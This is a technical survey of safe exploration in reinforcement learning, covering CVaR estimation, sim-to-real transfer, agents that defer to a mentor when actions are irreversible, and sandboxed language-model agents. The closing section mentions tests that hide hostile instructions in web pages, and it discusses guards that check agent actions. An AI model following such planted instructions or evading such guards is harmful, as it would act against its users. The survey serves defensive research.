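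Each $\sigma_g$ is unknown at the start, so Tail-Influence Sampling uses part of the query budget for a pilot round that samples every pair equally. It estimates each $\sigma_g$ from the pilot and allocates the remaining queries based on these estimates, with a small share for every pair. In a simulated walk along a cliff, its squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs of the same total number of steps, and 41% lower than with an allocation based on how often the policy visits each pair.

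The method does badly when the pilot is misleading. In a test where every pair mattered equally, its error was 4.3 to 5.4 times that of equal sampling. If the pilot misses a rare disaster, the method gives the dangerous pair too few queries to discover it. This contributed to poor results when Bourigault and colleagues evaluated language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers to multiple-choice questions. With six calls per question, the method had a higher error than equal sampling for two of six models. An "anchored" version, which averages the tail-based shares with shares based on visits, cut the error to 6% to 9% of the equal-sampling error for all six.

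Targeting the tail is unnecessary when less than a fraction α of runs are imperfect. With α = 5%, the worst 5% of runs then include all the imperfect runs and some perfect ones, so CVaR moves with the average. In a test on financial calculations, where errors were this rare for many questions, an allocation that targeted the average did better than the anchored method in 15 of 16 settings.

### The luck of the training data

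An accurate estimate of one policy's CVaR still omits a source of risk, because repeating the exploration might have led to a different policy. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) shows that this risk can matter even if every policy the learner might choose is optimal.

In one example, option A always costs 1, while option B costs 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Both have a CVaR of 1 at the 50% level. A learner sees one past outcome of B, then chooses A if that outcome was 2 and B otherwise. If this is repeated many times, on average nine of every 16 cases have a cost of 0, four have a cost of 1, and three have a cost of 2. The worst eight average (3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/8 = 1.25.

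Besbes and Rieger call the additional 0.25 the sample-risk premium. It would be zero if the measure were an average, because averaging over datasets and then over outcomes gives the same result as averaging over both at once. In their numerical examples, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of the gap between the learned decisions and the best decision for a known distribution.

The analysis covers single decisions, such as how much stock to order, rather than policies with many steps. But a company that trains a separate robot at each of 100 sites faces the same combination of risks, since its worst results will come partly from sites with unlucky training data. To measure the combined risk, the company would have to repeat both exploration and training several times and pool the outcomes.

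### Events that are missing from the data

Reweighting the explorer's data cannot produce an event that the data don't contain. Two environments can generate identical records but differ in what happens after an action the explorer never took, or in a disaster that happened not to occur. The data cannot distinguish between them, so any estimate of the missing event's probability or severity depends on an assumption. Chandak and colleagues' bound assumes a worst possible return, Kim and Oh's formula assumes a bell curve, and a fitted model assumes that unfamiliar situations resemble familiar ones.

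If a disaster is possible under actions the explorer took but never occurs in the data, the data limit how probable it is but not how large its cost could be. Even after 10,000 episodes of the target policy itself without a disaster, the chance of one per episode could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If the disaster cost 10,000, it could raise the CVaR of cost at level 5% by as much as 60.

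The explorer's 10,000 trajectories in the ten-step example support a much weaker conclusion. Twelve failure-free episodes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%, so every outcome in the worst 5% could be a failure. Without further assumptions, 59 supervised, failure-free episodes of the target policy would be stronger evidence, because they would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

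## Exploring in simulation and deploying conservatively

Crashes in a simulator do no damage, so the agent can explore freely during training, and only the policy deployed on the real machine has to be cautious. Engineers can also run that policy in the simulator as often as they like and count its failures directly. But both the training and the failure counts depend on the simulator, and the real machine will differ from it in friction, mass, delays and sensor noise.

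The usual defence is domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator, each with randomly chosen physical properties. In its basic form, it maximises the average reward over all versions, and any cost limit applies to the average cost.

### Training on the worst simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, replace the average with CVaR. Let $p$ be a simulator's physical properties, drawn from a distribution that expresses what engineers believe about the real machine, and let $\eta(\pi,p)$ be the policy's expected return in that simulator. EPOpt looks for the policy that maximises

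$$\mathbb E_p\big[\eta(\pi,p)\;\big|\;\eta(\pi,p)\le q_\alpha\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a share α of the simulators. The tail here consists of simulators rather than episodes, so this CVaR guards against epistemic uncertainty about the machine.

In each training round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy on the worst fraction α of the runs, which is 24 runs when α is 10%. Because each simulator gets only one run, those 24 can include unlucky episodes from ordinary simulators.

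Learning was unstable when α was small from the start, so Rajeswaran and colleagues kept α at 100% for the first 100 of 200 rounds and then switched to the target level. CeSoR, described earlier, makes the same change gradually.

They tested EPOpt only in simulation. One test used a one-legged hopping robot whose torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied:

| Training | Average return | 10th percentile of returns |
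|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| All simulators (α = 100%) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Variety alone nearly doubled the average return. Training on the worst 10% then lowered that average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% gave a lower average and a lower 10th percentile than training on the worst 10%.

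EPOpt can also use data from the target machine to shift the distribution of simulators towards it. In one test, the target was a simulated hopper far from the initial distribution. EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, while an ordinary learner starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. EPOpt has no separate safety constraint, so it treats a fall during those episodes only as lost reward.

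### Too narrow a range, and too wide

Suppose a delivery robot detects obstacles 2.5 metres ahead and has to stop before hitting them. At $v$ metres per second, on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$, it needs about $v^2/(20\mu)$ metres to stop. The robot earns more reward the faster it drives. The simulators have friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8.

The fastest speed that is safe in every simulator is 5 metres per second, because the stopping distance at a friction of 0.5 is 25/(20 × 0.5) = 2.5 metres. A policy trained against the worst simulator would choose this speed and never have a collision in simulation. If the real floor is wet and has a friction of 0.3, the robot needs 4.2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second.

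The engineers might respond by widening the range. If it extends down to a friction of 0.02, the robot can drive at only 1 metre per second, although 3.9 would be safe on the wet floor. If the range includes a floor with no grip at all, the only safe policy is to stand still. More training won't help, because the range causes the stagnation.

Simulating a wider range of friction may also miss the real difference between the simulators and the robot. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late and no simulator includes a delay, a robot driving at 5 metres per second travels an extra metre before it starts to slow down. It then hits the obstacle even on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8.

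### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow movement commands without bending its joints too far. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met their cost limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both machines. Policies trained with SPiDR met the limits on both, in five trials per policy with the car and ten with the robot.

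The extra caution did little harm to performance. The walking robot's reward fell about as much from simulation to reality with SPiDR as with plain domain randomisation. The car did better with SPiDR, because the less cautious policy often overshot the goal.

At each simulated step, SPiDR runs $n$ versions of the simulator from the same state with the same action. It measures how much their predictions of the next state differ and adds this to the cost:

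$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then trains the policy with $\tilde c$ in place of $c$.

In the braking example, if a whole stop counts as one step, the simulators with friction 0.5 and 0.8 predict stopping distances of 2.5 and 1.56 metres at 5 metres per second, with a variance of 0.22. At half that speed, the variance is one sixteenth as large. If the cost limit is 1 and $\lambda$ is 10, the robot may drive at up to 4.1 metres per second, which is still too fast for the wet floor. If $\lambda$ is 15, the maximum is 3.7, which is safe. SPiDR can therefore protect the robot on a floor that none of the simulators contains, because their predictions differ most at speeds where friction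 matters. But the simulations don't show that a $\lambda$ of 10 is too small.

The theory has the same gap. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most

$$\text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average distance between simulated and real dynamics},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the expected future cost changes from one state to another. If the penalty covers the second term, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. The true distance is unknown, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. The paper proves a high-probability bound on the distance in terms of this disagreement, but the bound includes a term for how far reality lies from the mixture of simulators. Adding more simulators does not shrink that term, so engineers have to assume that it is small.

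As and colleagues recommend tuning $\lambda$ on the real machine, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. This should keep the first trials safe, but it means that the policies' level of caution depends on real trials, even though SPiDR trains them without real data.

Simpler forms of caution did not work as well. On the real car, plain domain randomisation with stricter cost limits in simulation reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even when the simulated limit was zero. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the throttle setting's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe either. SPiDR met the limit in all six simulated tasks where the test conditions differed from training, while plain domain randomisation met it in none.

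### A laboratory stage and a backup policy

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) added a more realistic training stage between the simulator and the real world. They tested the result on a four-legged robot that used a colour camera to navigate ten real indoor spaces, three times each. Their method gave lower bounds of 70–90% on expected performance and safety in unfamiliar environments. Thirty runs are only a rough check on these bounds, because the margin of error for a success rate of 80% would be about 15 percentage points.

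In the first stage (Sim), a performance policy learns to reach targets while a backup policy learns to avoid obstacles, and collisions do not matter. In the second stage (Lab), the robot practises in surroundings more like those where it will be deployed. Collisions now matter, so the backup policy overrides actions that its safety critic rates as too dangerous. The override stays on in the third stage (Real).

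The critic learns from distances rather than from collisions alone. Let $g(s)$ be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that it reaches zero on contact. The critic estimates

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 during training, $Q$ approaches the highest value that $g$ will reach if the robot takes action $a$ and then steers as safely as possible. Suppose a robot is 0.6 metres from a chair. One action would bring it no closer than 0.2 metres, and another would bring it within 0.05 metres, so their values are −0.2 and −0.05. With a threshold of −0.1, the robot may take the first action, but the backup policy overrides the second.

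This critic can learn from near misses, while the critics in SQRL and Recovery RL learn only from whether a violation occurred. Hsu and colleagues report up to 77% fewer safety violations in Lab training and up to 38% fewer in testing with this critic than with the other two.

The guarantee covers a distribution of policies, which take different routes around obstacles. Each run scores between 0 and 1 for the task, but any collision reduces its score to 0. If $P_0$ is the distribution after Sim, $P$ the distribution after Lab and $N$ the number of Lab environments, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

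$$R_{\text{real}}(P)\ge R_{\text{lab}}(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL term measures how much the Lab stage changed the policies. With an average Lab score of 0.9, a KL term of 5 and a δ of 1%, the guaranteed real score is 0.65 with 100 Lab environments and 0.82 with 1,000.

The theorem holds only if the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab environments. The Lab stage in these experiments was simulated because, as *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* explains, a reasonably tight bound requires at least a few hundred environments. The guarantee therefore covers new rooms of the same kind, but not differences between simulated and physical rooms.

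### How often the limit fails on hardware

Plain domain randomisation exceeded its limit on both machines that As and colleagues tested, but two machines are too few to establish a general failure rate. Newer studies give mixed results.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, tested three trained policies in four settings each, with 30 runs per combination in simulation and 30 on a real arm. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but simulated and real violation rates had a correlation of only 0.09. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because with 30 runs the typical error in measuring a true violation rate of 10% is about five percentage points. The types of accident did carry over from simulation to the real arm. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both.

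*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a wheeled Jackal robot trained under a limit on the CVaR of cost. The cautious policy's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials provide little evidence of how the policy would perform in unfamiliar buildings.

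In both studies, success and safety changed by different amounts on the real machine, so engineers have to measure them separately. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm can keep placing objects accurately while exceeding its force limits.

Testing each policy before adopting it can also reduce the need for caution in simulation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) compared methods that repeatedly replace a safe policy with a better one. SPiDR stayed safe in every environment without such tests, but earned less reward than the paper's own method, Dejavu, which uses them. High-confidence policy improvement, described earlier, was also safe but barely improved.

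### Carrying exploration policies to the robot

SPiDR makes the agent avoid actions for which simulators' predictions differ, but trying those actions on the real machine could show which simulator is accurate. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang et al., 2024) proposes training exploratory policies in the simulator, then running them in reality to collect data.

The researchers tested this approach on a real Franka robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. A policy trained for the task in simulation failed on the arm, even with domain randomisation, so they continued training on the arm itself. The arm failed to learn the task in all six runs where the task policy collected the data, but succeeded in all six where 15 exploration policies collected it. These policies had learned in simulation to behave differently from one another while still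 earning some task reward, and they pushed the puck more often than the task policy did. If both ways of collecting data were equally effective, a split this extreme would occur about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

In a simulated reaching task, a transferred task policy never touched the target, so it earned no reward and the learner had nothing to learn from. The exploration policies touched the target occasionally, which was enough for the learner to solve the task.

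A constructed example shows how large the difference can be. An agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. To find out which policy is best, it has to take the first action 19 times in a row and then observe what happens. The simulator is wrong only about that last transition, but this error makes its best policy always take the second action. An agent that acts at random would reach the decisive state only once in about 524,000 episodes. A policy trained in the simulator to reach that state gets there every time, because the simulator is right about the earlier steps.

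Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a more general result for episodes of $H$ steps with $A$ actions, under these conditions:

- The simulator and reality have the same states, actions and rewards, and their transition probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$.
- In both, the transition probabilities depend on $d$ features of the state and action. The simulator's features are known.
- Policies in the simulator can reach every direction in the space of features. A number $\lambda^\star$ measures how easily.
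- The learner's class of functions can represent the values it has to estimate.
- The simulator is accurate enough that $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\le\lambda^\star/(64\,dHA^3)$.

The learner then finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after on the order of $d^2H^{16}/\epsilon^8$ real episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The exploration policies must also switch to random actions partway through each episode, because the features that matter in reality may differ from the simulator's. By contrast, using the simulator's best policy with random variations can take exponentially many episodes in $H$.

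The accuracy condition is strict. With 10 features, 20 steps and four actions, $\lambda^\star$ can be at most 0.1, so the simulator's probabilities may be wrong by no more than about one in 8 million. By the simulation lemma, a standard result, using the simulator's best policy directly loses at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$, which here is about 0.0001 when the highest possible return is 20. The theorem therefore proves an advantage when the loss from direct transfer is already tiny, but on the robot arm that loss was large. The six successful runs are better evidence of the method's practical value than the theorem is.

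Neither the theorem nor the experiment includes a cost limit. Pushing a puck the wrong way does no harm, but these exploration policies would need a safeguard on a car, such as the cost check and simulator-trained fallback policy that SOOPER uses on its race car.

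## Agents that ask a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Every method so far assumes that something limits the damage, such as a safe starting policy, a simulator or a reset after each episode. An agent with no such protection faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which one is good. Unlike the learner in the 100-round example, it cannot go back to a known option after a bad try, so it needs information from someone else.

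### Trying everything, including destruction

Some theorists have asked for less than a good outcome from the start. They ask only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest goal is dangerous. An agent with policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

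$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1 as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, because no other policy would do better there.

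The theorem concerns any event $E$, such as the agent's destruction. $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for $k$ steps would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward for the rest of time. Under this assumption, $E$ either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. When $E$ is destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost most of its power to act.

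The main step of the proof shows that, to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, an agent must try every plan infinitely often, including plans that could destroy it. Suppose the agent tries some plan only seven times, even though it keeps getting the chance to try it again. Some other computable environment is identical to the real one except that an eighth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that eighth try, so it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a plan worth 1 while the value of what it does instead stays below 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. If each try of a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

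A similar theorem covers agents whose shortfall approaches zero only when averaged over time. Neither theorem gives a timescale, and both apply only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. They are a reason not to demand this guarantee, but they are not predictions about any particular robot.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can avoid this outcome by giving up exploration. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a known action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time, possibly never, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the known action, so the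 agent never does. If the second action becomes rewarding at step 200, the agent stagnates, still getting 0.5 per step when it could get 1.

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. When Mentee defers, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the result. Unlike the baseline policies in earlier sections, the mentor's policy is unknown to the agent at first. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

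Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, because a wrong generalisation can still destroy Mentee when it acts on its own beliefs.

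### The worst of the plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own actions cautious too. Their agent assigns a probability to each of its world models and updates them as it observes. At every step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

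Suppose a robot can take a known route or a shortcut:

| World model | Probability | Value of known route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |

With β at 95%, the robot considers models 1 and 2. The shortcut is worth 0.1 in the worse of them, so the robot prefers the known route, which is worth 0.5.

To decide whether to ask, the robot draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, each according to its current probability. It asks if the mentor would earn more in that model than the robot's own worst-case value plus a random margin, say between 0 and 2. Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to take either route. Then 45% of the time, it draws model 1 and a mentor who takes the shortcut. In that case the mentor would earn 0.3 more than the robot's worst-case value, which exceeds the margin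 15% of the time, so the robot asks on 6.75% of steps. It also asks whenever every action has a worst-case value of zero.

If the mentor takes the shortcut and it goes well, model 1 becomes more probable. Once model 1 alone passes 95%, the robot takes the shortcut without asking. If the mentor always takes the known route, the robot learns to expect that and asks less and less. It may then never find out that the shortcut was safe.

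Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the pessimistic policy's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. These results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu_E$ be a world identical to the real one until event $E$ happens, after which reward is zero forever, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be the probability the agent gives this model at the start. The agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice, with probability at least

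$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, no observation is evidence for the real world over $\mu_E$, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, $\mu_E$ remains among the models the agent considers, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. Designers do not need to be able to define $E$, as long as recognising it takes no more computation than the agent's class of models allows.

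The required pessimism can be extreme. If the real world starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and $\mu_E$ is a hundredth as probable, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. If that brings the real world's probability close to 1, a β of about 0.9999 is enough. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful events that have never happened before, so the agent is equally reluctant to cause either.

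### Asking when nothing similar is on record

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes this probability, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. The agent aims to survive all $T$ rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

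They assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Being able to ask a mentor does not by itself keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, its chance of survival also goes to zero in the worst case, even when the mentor is certain to survive.

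The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, with situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wrong action then causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 90% of the sections unexplored and guesses wrong there about half the time. It makes about 450,000 mistakes and has roughly a 1-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

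Extra risk and questions to the mentor both become rare if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a good learner makes even against an adversary, is sufficient. A finite VC dimension, a measure of how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can fit, is also sufficient if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

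The algorithm has two parts. A standard learner predicts the mentor's action and occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. A second rule makes the agent ask if no recorded situation with that same answer is close enough. Suppose a robot has to ford streams, the distance threshold is 5 cm, and the mentor has so far chosen to cross at a depth of 10 cm and wait at 40 cm. The robot then meets four streams in turn:

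| Depth | Predicted action | Nearest record with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | Cross | 10 cm | Robot crosses |
| 22 cm | Cross | 10 cm | Robot asks; mentor waits |
| 38 cm | Cross | 10 cm | Robot asks; mentor waits |
| 24 cm | Wait | 22 cm | Robot waits |

The third stream is only 2 cm from a recorded one, but the mentor chose to wait there, so that record doesn't support crossing. The robot doesn't need to ask about the fourth because of what the mentor did at the second. If each centimetre changes the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, a mistake the robot makes without asking adds at most 0.5 points.

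The total extra risk is therefore at most $L$ times the threshold times the expected number of mistakes. A smaller threshold makes mistakes milder but requires more questions. With $n$ features, halving the threshold can multiply the number of questions by $2^n$. The algorithm sets the threshold according to the planned number of rounds. As that number grows, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds with a question go to zero.

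### Irreversible dynamics

An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could both avoid catastrophe and earn a high reward in a world it can permanently change, and Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. The agent acts for $T$ steps without resets, and its regret is the reward the mentor would have earned *on the mentor's own path* minus the reward the agent earned on its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$, although the agent would still meet an asymptotic standard.

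The algorithm is the same as before. The proof applies local generalisation to the environment's transitions and splits the regret into two parts: regret from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and regret from acting worse than the mentor in the states reached. Let $R$ bound the total extra risk from the catastrophe problem. At any step, the agent's distribution over states differs from the mentor's by at most about $R$, which adds at most $TR$ to the regret over the whole run. In the simplest version, which also applies local generalisation to rewards, worse actions add at most another $R$. The total regret is then at most $(T+1)R$, and because $R$ goes to zero, the average regret per step does too.

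The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features. With two features and a million steps, the bound is about 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. With ten features, it rises to about 53% of steps, and it would take $10^{22}$ steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that initial offline data could reduce these numbers considerably, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

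### When the situation is new to the mentor too

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so they are easy to satisfy when the mentor is bad. If one in 10,000 of the mentor's answers leads to a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100,000 questions is about 0.005%. The theorem still holds, because a mentor with that error rate would do even worse acting alone for all million steps. The pessimistic agent's safety theorem likewise excludes anything the mentor does.

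Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to build the system. Cohen and colleagues would choose a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They also argue that a mentor who acts can be safer than one who only vetoes, because people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when a machine begins it, even if they would never carry it out themselves. This is a good reason to let the mentor do the exploring, but the argument is strongest where the mentor has sound habits. Late in a long run, the agent's remaining questions will tend to come from rare situations, where those habits are least reliable.

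### Computation

Cohen and Hutter say their agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, but they hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference, but their algorithm must keep a weight for every policy in a large representative set. For the stream example, with one feature and a million rounds, the 2024 paper's upper bound on the size of this set is 410,000. With two features and a VC dimension of 10, the bound is about $10^{64}$. Their agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, and they describe the related task of detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.

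In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) present a more practical method for a milder problem. They trained agents on simulated control tasks to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to request help when they enter one. These agents needed less data and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. But they ask for help only after the mistake, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, so the method works only if a person can undo the damage.

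### Doing better than the mentor

The pessimistic agent can outperform a mentor who sometimes acts better than usual. If the mentor flips a coin between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, for any value of β. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit any pattern that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that people often overlook such patterns. In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen concedes that a more pessimistic agent would almost certainly be less likely to exceed human performance, and that it would need more observations before it started to act.

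Plaut and colleagues' agent has less room to improve on its mentor, because it never uses rewards and learns only what the mentor would do. They point to an earlier algorithm by Kosoy that reaches the best possible reward in the long run with a suboptimal mentor. The algorithm requires a finite number of states and hypotheses about the world, and a mentor that takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent surpasses the mentor by consistently taking the best action, which the mentor takes only sometimes.

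## Language-model agents that explore in sandboxes and act in the real world

A mentor matters most when a single wrong action can do irreparable damage. In much of the work companies give to language-model agents, mistakes are easier to recover from. Such an agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a web form, and reads the result. Engineers can copy a folder of code, let the agent break the copy, keep the attempt that worked and delete the rest.

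Sandboxing separates exploration from execution by place, as training in a simulator does, but the sandbox runs the same software as the real system, so the gap between simulation and reality can be much smaller. Most of the earlier methods use separate policies for exploring and acting, whereas a language-model agent typically uses the same model, with the same weights, for both.

### Copy, try and roll back

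A software sandbox is often a container, which gives programs their own files and processes and blocks them from the rest of the machine. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe a system that adds three operations:

- A snapshot freezes the sandbox between two actions and saves its files and running programs. It also marks the current position in a log of requests to outside services.
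- A rollback returns the sandbox and the outside services to an earlier snapshot.
- A fork copies a snapshot into a second sandbox, so that the agent can try two approaches at once.

Outside services such as a company's database usually offer no snapshots, so Planarian uses compensating actions to undo earlier requests one at a time. If the agent asks to delete 50 customer records, the system saves those rows and deletes them in a single transaction. On a rollback, it works through the log from the latest request to the earliest and restores the rows. It rejects any request it cannot undo. The prototype supports only database commands.

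The agent remembers what it tried before a rollback, so it can avoid repeating the mistake. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. If it notices every failure and can redo a failed step once, its completion rate rises to 90%. If it notices only half of its failures, the rate is 57%.

Guo and colleagues tested rollback on three video games with a limit of 100 steps. With rollback, the agent scored 15 times as high in Mario and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots alone also raised scores somewhat, perhaps because the pauses changed the games' timing, so rollback accounts for only part of the gain. On administration and database tasks, the system added only 1–3% to the running time. The experiment is evidence that rollback helps agents avoid getting stuck, but not that it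 makes them safer, because Guo and colleagues did not measure harmful actions and dying in Mario does no real harm.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety more directly. The system makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, holds outward-facing actions in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In tests, it exposed violations spread over several steps that existing defences missed.

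### Looking ahead before a web action

An agent cannot copy somebody else's website, but it can try to predict what an action there will do. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a second language model as a world model, which predicts the consequences of each action before the agent takes it:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model reads the current screen, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task.
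3. It lists any policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

In one example, an agent wants to change a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change would fix the immediate problem but break other programs that rely on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

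The SafePred experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The WASP tests hide hostile instructions in web pages, and OS-Harm covers desktop tasks. HarmonyGuard, the comparison method, also checks each action but does not look ahead.

| Tests | Guard | Complied with policies | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
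| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% |

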